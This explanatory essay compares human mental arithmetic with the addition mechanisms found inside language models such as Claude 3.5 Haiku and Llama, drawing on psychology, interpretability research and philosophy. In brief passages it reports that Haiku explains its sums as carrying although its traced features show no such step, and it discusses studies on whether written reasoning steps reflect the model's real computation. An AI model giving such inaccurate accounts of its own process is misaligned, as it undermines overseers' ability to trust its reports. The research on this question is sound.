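For a long time, nearly all researchers agreed that adults remember the answers to the smallest sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot questioned this after timing 91 students on the 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4. Response times rose steadily as either number increased, by about 20 ms for each unit of the sum when ties such as 2+2 are excluded. They proposed that adults count by moving quickly along a mental number line or the sequence of number words. For 3+2, a person would move three steps and then two more, too fast to notice.

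They doubt that practice can explain the differences. For example, 2+4 took over 90 ms longer than 2+1, though adults have presumably seen both countless times. By comparison, a fifty-fold difference in word frequency changes recognition time by only about 15 ms.

Uittenhove and colleagues then looked at the 51 students who said they remembered almost all answers up to 10. When these students added two different numbers from 1 to 4, their times still rose by 47 ms per unit. Their times didn't rise on problems with totals from 7 to 10 that included a number above 4 but no 1. The researchers suggest that the fast counting works only for quantities that fit into a single focus of attention, which holds about four items.

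Fayol and Thevenot (2012), in *The use of procedural knowledge in simple addition and subtraction problems*, found more evidence of a general procedure. People added and subtracted faster when they saw the plus or minus sign 150 ms before the numbers, but seeing the multiplication sign early did not help them multiply. Seeing the sign first lets a person prepare a procedure, but they can't look up an answer until they see the numbers.

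The counting theory has several problems. It predicts equal times for 1+4 and 2+3, which both take five steps, but in Uittenhove and colleagues' data these sums took about 817 and 886 ms respectively. The students also described their methods in a separate session, so some may have counted deliberately during the timed one.

In *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, Campbell and Chen tested whether practice transfers between sums. If people solve 4+3 by counting from 4 to 7, they pass through 5 and 6, so practising 4+3 should also speed up 4+2. Practice transfers this way for letter sums, which people solve by counting, but in three experiments with 108 participants it didn't transfer for ordinary sums. *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* reports a size effect in both age groups for all sums except ties, and argues that this contradicts a theory with separate mechanisms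 for very small and slightly larger sums.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, reply to critics who see no boundary at 4. They say that the boundary disappears only if the critics leave out the sums of 9 and 10. They add that interference between stored facts should also produce a size effect in the medium sums, where Uittenhove and colleagues found none. Brain imaging also supports their view. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that, as people get older, a region of the parietal lobes responds more strongly to changes in the size of very small sums. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, argues that the evidence for pure recall isn't conclusive either. Researchers still disagree about whether adults recall the answers to sums as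 familiar as 2+3 or count rapidly to reach them.

It also affects how far researchers can trust what people say about their own methods. If the counting theory is right, those 51 students counted to solve the very small sums, although they all said they remembered the answers. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that asking people about their methods can also change the methods they use, so Uittenhove and colleagues asked only after the timed session.

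### Exact answers and rough estimates

The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble an older distinction in psychology. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues argued that people use different systems for exact and approximate arithmetic. They taught volunteers fluent in Russian and English to solve problems in one language, then tested them in the same language or the other one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Numbers and Our Divided Brain*, the volunteers took a full second longer when the language changed, but only on exact problems. Brain imaging fitted this result, with exact arithmetic activating networks involved in associating words and approximate arithmetic activating areas in both parietal lobes that process visual and spatial information.

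The resemblance to Haiku is only partial, because people in the experiment used one system or the other depending on the question, while Haiku uses both pathways to produce a single exact answer.

The models' exact arithmetic also seems less tied to one format. For example, Llama uses the same neurons to add months and plain numbers, while the volunteers' exact skills transferred poorly even from one language to another. But the Llama test measures whether components are shared, while the human test measures whether new learning carries over.

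People's rough sense of number follows Weber's law, by which the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Infants and animals show this pattern as well. A simple way to write it is to let the noise in an estimate grow in proportion to the number:

$$\sigma = w\,n.$$

Here $n$ is the number, $\sigma$ is the typical error and $w$ is a constant. People can easily see that 20 dots are more than 10, but they have trouble seeing that 110 are more than 100, although both pairs differ by 10.

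An estimate with this kind of noise would be too imprecise to pick out 95 from the other numbers ending in 5, which requires an error of less than 5. If $w$ is 0.15, a made-up but plausible value, the typical error at 95 is about 14, and the estimate is close enough only about 27% of the time. For the estimate to be close enough 95% of the time, the typical error would have to be about 2.6, or less than 3% of the sum. Haiku's magnitude pathway must therefore be much more precise than an estimate with $w = 0.15$, at least for numbers below 100. People can also do better when they read digits, because digits specify the number exactly.

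### Rejecting 36+59=94

A rough estimate and a little information about the last digit also help people check an answer. In verification experiments, people judge whether a finished sum is right. They tend to reject a wrong answer faster when it is far off, or when it is odd but should be even, or vice versa. For example, a person can tell without adding that 36 + 59 is not 94, because the sum of an even number and an odd number must be odd.

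| Proposed answer | Odd? | About the right size? | Ends in 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | No | Yes | No |
| 93 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 195 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 85 | Yes | Nearly | Yes |

The hardest wrong answer to reject is 85, which passes the parity check and is only 10 away from the right answer. People use parity here to check a finished answer, whereas Llama's period-2 neurons help produce the answer.

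### Which numbers seem similar

Psychologists can also study how people represent numbers without asking them to calculate. They ask people how similar the two numbers in each pair from a set are, then look for a structure that explains the ratings. The classic reference is *The internal representation of numbers* (Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham, 1975). Navarro and Lee later modelled a well-known set of similarities between the numbers 0 to 9 using continuous dimensions, which could include magnitude, and discrete features, which could include being even. Jansen and Foushee report in *Similarity judgments determine consistency of implicit number conceptions across ages* that children in kindergarten attend only to magnitude, and that by middle school they also consider properties such as parity.

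Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, put the same kind of question to six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The models rated every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One comes from research on people, who are less sensitive to differences between larger numbers:

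$$d_{\text{Log}}(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}.$$

The formula simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so it depends only on that ratio, as in Weber's law. The paper adds a tiny constant to each number so that the formula also works for 0. The other measure, the Levenshtein distance, treats numbers as strings of characters and counts the characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

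| Pair | Distance by size | Distance as strings |
|---|---|---|
| 95 and 96 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 95 and 100 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 95 and 195 | 0.51 | 1 |

The number 100 is closer to 95 in size than 195 is, but 195 is closer as a string. On average, size alone explained about 61% of the variance in the models' ratings, string distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The plain difference between the numbers, without the logarithm, worked less well than the ratio measure.

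The context changed how much string distance and size each explained, but both still contributed. String distance alone explained 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, by writing them as int(95) as in a program, and 31% when it marked them as text. In base 4, where Llama 3.1 70B has presumably seen far fewer numbers, string distance explained more than size did, 37% against 34%.

The mixture also appears inside a model. Marjieh and colleagues fitted probes to layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the probe for size correlated at 0.92 with size distance but also at 0.39 with string distance. Some of the correlation with string distance is unavoidable, since numbers of similar size often share digits.

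It can also affect decisions. In one test, the model must choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a compound when the target is 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and all are from 2024.

This supports a partial similarity between the models and people, since both are more sensitive to ratios than to plain differences, at least outside arithmetic. But the study compared the models with a formula based on human research, not with people's ratings of the same pairs, so it can't show how much shared digits influence people. Neither measure includes parity, although the small circles in the models' representations encode it and older children consider it. Parity may explain some of the variance that the two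 measures don't.

### Point by point

Most of the human evidence comes from behaviour, such as response times, errors and people's own reports, while most of the model evidence comes from internal values that researchers can record and change. Researchers can't replace a number in a person's head halfway through a sum. The human studies also mainly use numbers from 1 to 9, while the model studies use numbers up to 99 or 300. A match in the table therefore means that the two look similar at this level of description, not that they share a mechanism.

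| Aspect | People | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Remember many small sums, though some may be counted very fast (behaviour) | Lookup-table features for pairs such as 6 and 9 (internals) | Alike, if people do remember |
| Rough size | Estimates whose error grows with the number (behaviour and brain imaging) | A magnitude pathway, a line and large circles (internals) | Alike, though the models' estimate must be finer |
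| Last digit | Use odd and even to reject wrong answers (behaviour) | Find it separately from the size (internals) | Unknown whether people have a separate step |
| Order of steps | Count or split numbers one step at a time, unless they remember the answer (behaviour and reports) | Work out size and last digit in parallel (internals) | Different, except for remembered sums |
| Types of error | More errors on larger sums, and confusion with related facts (behaviour) | Often off by 10 in GPT-J, or by 1 where a carry is uncertain in Qwen (behaviour and internals) | Different, with some overlap |
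| Speed against difficulty | Slower on harder sums (behaviour) | Same number of layers for every one-token answer (design) | Different |
| Self-report | May say they remembered when they counted (behaviour, disputed) | Haiku describes carrying, which its traced features don't show (internals) | Alike in that reports can be wrong |

People's errors differ most clearly from the models' in multiplication. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* gives the example of 8×6, which people may associate with 56 as well as 48, because 56 is a neighbouring entry in the times table. The error comes from confusing two stored facts. A language model could make the same error if it stores products in a similar way, but the model studies described above haven't traced such errors. People who forget to carry are off by 10. GPT-J is also often off by 10, but forgotten carries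 don't seem to explain its errors.

Speed is hard to compare because a model uses the same number of layers for every token. The layer where the right answer first appears might be a closer counterpart to response time. In GPT-NeoX, answers to smaller sums appeared in earlier layers than answers to larger ones. This looks a little like the problem-size effect, in which people take longer on larger problems, but the cause could be quite different. Practice, interference and counting are all possible explanations for the effect in people, and nobody has tested whether any of them explains the difference between layers.

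Researchers have stronger evidence for checking the model's self-reports than for checking people's. They can compare Haiku's explanation with a graph of its features, although the graph is incomplete. For the students who said they remembered the answer to 2+3, researchers rely mainly on response times, which the two sides of the counting dispute interpret differently.

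## What the mechanisms show about how alien the models' cognition is

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, survey the circuits that researchers have found in language models, including those for addition, and conclude that they reveal "a profound alienness". Someone who starts from arithmetic alone needs four premises to get there:

1. Language models give the same answers to sums as people do.
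2. They reach those answers by a different process.
3. A different process makes for a different kind of cognition.
4. Arithmetic is typical of the other things that language models do.

Beckmann and Queloz don't argue in exactly these steps, and arithmetic is only one of their examples. There is good evidence that the models' process differs from the human one, at least when the human one is schoolbook carrying. The premise that a different process means a different kind of cognition is much harder to defend.

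### Same answers, same function?

On small sums, models mostly give the same answers as people. Claude 3.5 Haiku got every sum of two numbers below 100 right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98% of them. But even if a model and a person agreed on every sum anyone has tried, they could differ on others, so the agreement would not show that they compute the same function.

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* applies it to language models. Imagine a person who has never added a number of 57 or more. All their past answers fit ordinary addition, but they fit an operation called "quus" equally well:

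$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

36 plus 59 is 95, but 36 quus 59 is 5. The person's past answers don't settle which of the two they meant by "+". A model's training text and every benchmark are also finite.

Researchers who can look inside a network have more evidence than its past answers. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network follows a rule for middle digits that turns 4447+5555 into 9002. That rule is a kind of quus, since it agrees with addition on almost all random sums but differs from it on long carry cascades. Quirke and Barez could predict this difference from the mechanism.

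Kripke's sceptic wouldn't accept this answer. The mechanism lets us predict what the network will output, but the sceptic can still ask why 9002 is a mistake in addition and not the correct result of some other operation. Kripke's solution was that a community settles the matter by correcting people who make mistakes. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also looks for a solution in the social function of language. On this view, no mechanism inside a brain or a network determines what "+" means, so the paradox alone can't make models alien.

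*Rethinking Evaluation* still distinguishes models from people, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a fixed list of past judgements. Developers do correct models during training, which narrows this difference. The paper also reports that models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often helped, but none eliminated the drop. The paper argues that a system with the rule for addition should get worse gradually, as its memory or precision runs out.

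The collapse is evidence that the model lacks something, but not necessarily the rule for addition. Most people who know how to add would also fail at 30-digit sums in their heads, and their accuracy would probably drop abruptly too as the numbers got longer. A network with a fixed number of layers has a comparable limit when it can't write out intermediate steps.

### Steps, representations and errors

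A system's arithmetic can be alien in its steps, in how it represents numbers, or in the mistakes it makes and how it copes with unfamiliar cases. It can be strange in one of these respects and ordinary in another. A simple adding circuit in a computer starts from the right and carries, as a schoolchild does, but it works in binary. A person who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36+60−1 uses ordinary decimal numbers but doesn't add digit by digit from the right.

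The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels, with a cash register as his example. The computational level is what the register computes, which is addition, and why addition suits the job. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and the steps it applies to them. The implementation level is the hardware. Marr noted that a child who carries digits may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, even though the child uses neurons and the register uses wires and transistors. On small sums, Llama computes roughly the same function as the child, but it uses a different algorithm and different hardware.

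The steps differ because the models work out the size and the last digit in parallel, and researchers have found no point at which Llama or Haiku adds a carried 1 to the tens. Beckmann and Queloz suggest in a footnote that finding remainders after division by 10 and 100 resembles carrying, which also builds up a sum in steps of 10, 100 and 1,000. The resemblance is loose, because a person who carries has to finish the ones before the tens, while the circle with period 100 doesn't depend on the circle with period 10.

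The circles probably look stranger than the steps. Goodfire grants that they may seem "like an alien solution", but points out that they are an example of Fourier decomposition, a common mathematical technique. It also compares them to a residue number system, which describes a number by its remainders. These parallels show that people can understand the representation, but not that anyone adds this way in their head.

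The periods come from human text, because people write numbers in base 10. Llama even uses the decimal periods for months, where Goodfire suggests a person might count through the names or picture them in a circle. Its first step, turning August into 8, also follows a human convention.

The models learned their notation from human text, but they can't have copied their procedure from it. Text contains sums, answers and written carrying, but very little about how people do quick sums in their heads. Training had to produce a procedure that fits into a few layers. Human text still influenced that procedure, since the GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues studied learned to compute exact remainders only when it had first been trained on ordinary text.

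Differences between the models' errors and people's probably matter most to users, who may expect a model to fail where a person would. Llama can find the right sum for "twenty months after October" and still name the wrong month. It also answers most weekday questions correctly when they add no more than a week, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, which is the same operation. This failure is less alien than it looks, because many people can name the day three days after Friday but wouldn't know how to calculate 5+3 modulo 7.

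### When a different process matters

Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a system can give sensible answers and still lack intelligence because of how it produces them. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

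Block accepted that intelligent beings can work in different ways. In the same paper, he imagines humans who trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and only later discover that Martian minds use very different mechanisms. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide then that the Martians aren't intelligent. He thinks the machine isn't intelligent because its processing lacks a certain richness, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits that he can't say much more about what this richness is.

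A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would be a small version of Block's machine, but Haiku's lookup-table features work differently. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" covers 100 sums, must be combined with an estimate of the sum's size to give an answer, and is also active in spreadsheets and journal citations. So when Haiku adds, it is more like the Martians than the machine with its stored conversations. This proves little about intelligence, because a pocket calculator also adds without looking up the answers.

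Some philosophers reject Block's argument altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, adding in a different way wouldn't affect whether a model is intelligent, and the argument for alienness would need other support.

Another common reply is multiple realisability, the idea that very different physical systems can be in the same mental state. Block and Fodor distinguish the claim that every particular mental state is identical to some physical state from the claim that every type of mental state is identical to one type of physical state. Only the second would rule out the same kind of mental state in a brain and a chip, so someone can believe that each sum they do is an event in their brain and still allow that a computer does sums. But multiple realisability is usually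 a point about different hardware with the same organisation, and language models also differ from people in their organisation.

How much this matters depends on how narrowly one defines adding. Under a broad definition, a system adds if it reliably turns two numbers into their sum, so both people and models qualify. Under a narrow one, adding means working through the columns from the right and carrying. Haiku doesn't add in this sense, but neither do people when they work out 36+59 as 36+60−1 or remember that 6+6 is 12.

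Whether two processes differ depends partly on the level of description, and this is also true when comparing networks. Zhong and colleagues treated the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms, but McCracken and colleagues later described both as versions of a single, more abstract one. A difference in steps therefore amounts to a different kind of cognition only if it also shows up elsewhere, for example in which new problems the system can solve.

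### Heuristics, algorithms and understanding

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, argues that relying on heuristics does make this kind of difference. Her main example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers could read the board state from its activations with 99.5% accuracy. A later analysis suggested that the network tracks the board through many local rules. For instance, one neuron updates three particular squares if someone has just played A4 and the two squares next to it are occupied.

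Mitchell compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which describe the paths of the planets with circles upon circles. An abstract world model would be more like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The rules give mostly correct results, but they are specific to one version of the game and couldn't easily be adapted to a 10×10 board. She mentions arithmetic as another area where researchers have found heuristics, and concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models is still lacking.

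Since she wrote this in February 2025, some evidence from arithmetic has counted against her view. For example, Llama uses the same 28 neurons for calendar questions and plain sums. The models' failures on long numbers fit her view better, because she predicts brittleness in unfamiliar cases.

Beckmann and Queloz are more willing to speak of understanding, which they define as grasping how things connect. They distinguish three kinds:

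- Conceptual understanding, when a model represents many descriptions of one thing with a single feature.
- State-of-the-world understanding, when it links features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, when it finds a compact procedure that covers many facts.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. The network first memorised sums, then replaced them with a circuit that uses trigonometric identities and works for sums it had never seen. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly describe the Clock as a real mathematical algorithm that the language model GPT-J learned from text. Beckmann and Queloz hold that one model can contain both heuristics and algorithms.

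Language models have been called a "motley mix of mechanisms". Many circuits of very different quality run in parallel, mostly independently, and the output combines their results. For example, some circuits find remainders and others estimate the range of the answer. A reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used a general principle or many shortcuts.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts and parallel processes too. But they argue that people can also override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many facts, while models don't look for simplicity in this way. Mitchell draws nearly the same contrast. She thinks people probably use both abstract models and heuristics, and guesses that limits on working memory, speed and energy force them to abstract. Language models have room for enormous numbers of specific rules. If so, a model is alien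 mainly because of how many mechanisms it can hold, and much less because of any single mechanism it uses for 36+59.

This contrast is a matter of degree, because training also pushes models to simplify. Weight decay removed the memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' network. Goodfire similarly attributes Llama's shared addition module to the limited number of parameters, which favours reuse.

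Beckmann and Queloz also separate "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed, from "fluid" understanding, which involves finding a new principle while solving a problem. They wrote that language models have more trouble than people with the fluid kind, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. That evidence soon weakened, because later reasoning models did much better on the original puzzles.

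### Whether arithmetic is typical

Parallel mechanisms occur well outside arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz explain that when Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of basketball and lowers those of the alternatives. Neither route has to produce the answer alone, as with 36+59.

Such routes can interfere with each other when a model does logic. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a circuit for the form of an argument alongside mechanisms that respond to its content. These mechanisms can override the circuit, making a model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as one in which all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call belief bias. They are more inclined to accept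 an argument when they believe its conclusion.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that matter only for a few specific inputs. Removing these weights made models worse at reciting texts and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. One model therefore contains both general and special-purpose machinery, and findings about one ability don't necessarily apply to another.

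Arithmetic may also make models look more alien than they are on other tasks. A sum has one exact answer, and the last digit of a number repeats every ten steps, which suits a circular representation. Schools teach an explicit procedure for adding, so people have a familiar method to compare with the model's. People don't learn to recognise faces or spoken words by such a procedure and can't describe how they do it, so a model that recognised words through many parallel, overlapping signals would seem much less strange.

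### One pass and long reasoning

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the detailed work on addition mainly covers open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly always sums that the model answers in one pass. The strongest models of 2026, however, solve hard mathematical problems after writing long chains of reasoning, in which they can record an interim result, refer back to it and correct it, as a person does on paper.

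The single forward pass that produces 95 looks unlike a schoolchild's addition, but when the model writes out its steps, the result can look very much like a schoolchild's work, even though each small sum still comes from a forward pass.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) notes that several studies question whether the written steps reflect the internal computation. The steps are part of the process only if the answer depends on them. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tests for this dependence on products of two-digit numbers. The prompt makes the model write two partial products, add them and state the answer. For 36×59, the partial products would be 36×9 = 324 and 36×50 = 1,800, which add up to 2,124.

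The researchers check separately whether the written numbers add up and whether the model used them. For the second check, they corrupt an intermediate value, for example by changing 324 to 334. A model that adds the partial products should then answer 2,134. If the answer doesn't reflect the corrupted value, they class it as direct recall. That label may be too narrow, because a model could also recalculate the product from 36 and 59, which are still in the prompt.

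*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examines the internals of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, during single steps of written reasoning. For isolated additions, simple probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one. The researchers then applied the same approach to 685 addition steps from the model's solutions to word problems. As with other linear probes, recovering the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one wouldn't prove that the model had computed it.

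Neither study shows how the strongest reasoning models add. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) comes closer to the general question, because it patches activations from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. But it deliberately excludes specialised reasoning models and covers only standard models prompted to reason step by step. Patching also requires access to a model's internal values, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models.

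Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 7 from DeepSeek-V3 but not from the much smaller Llama-3-8B, so larger models may have ways of adding that small ones lack.
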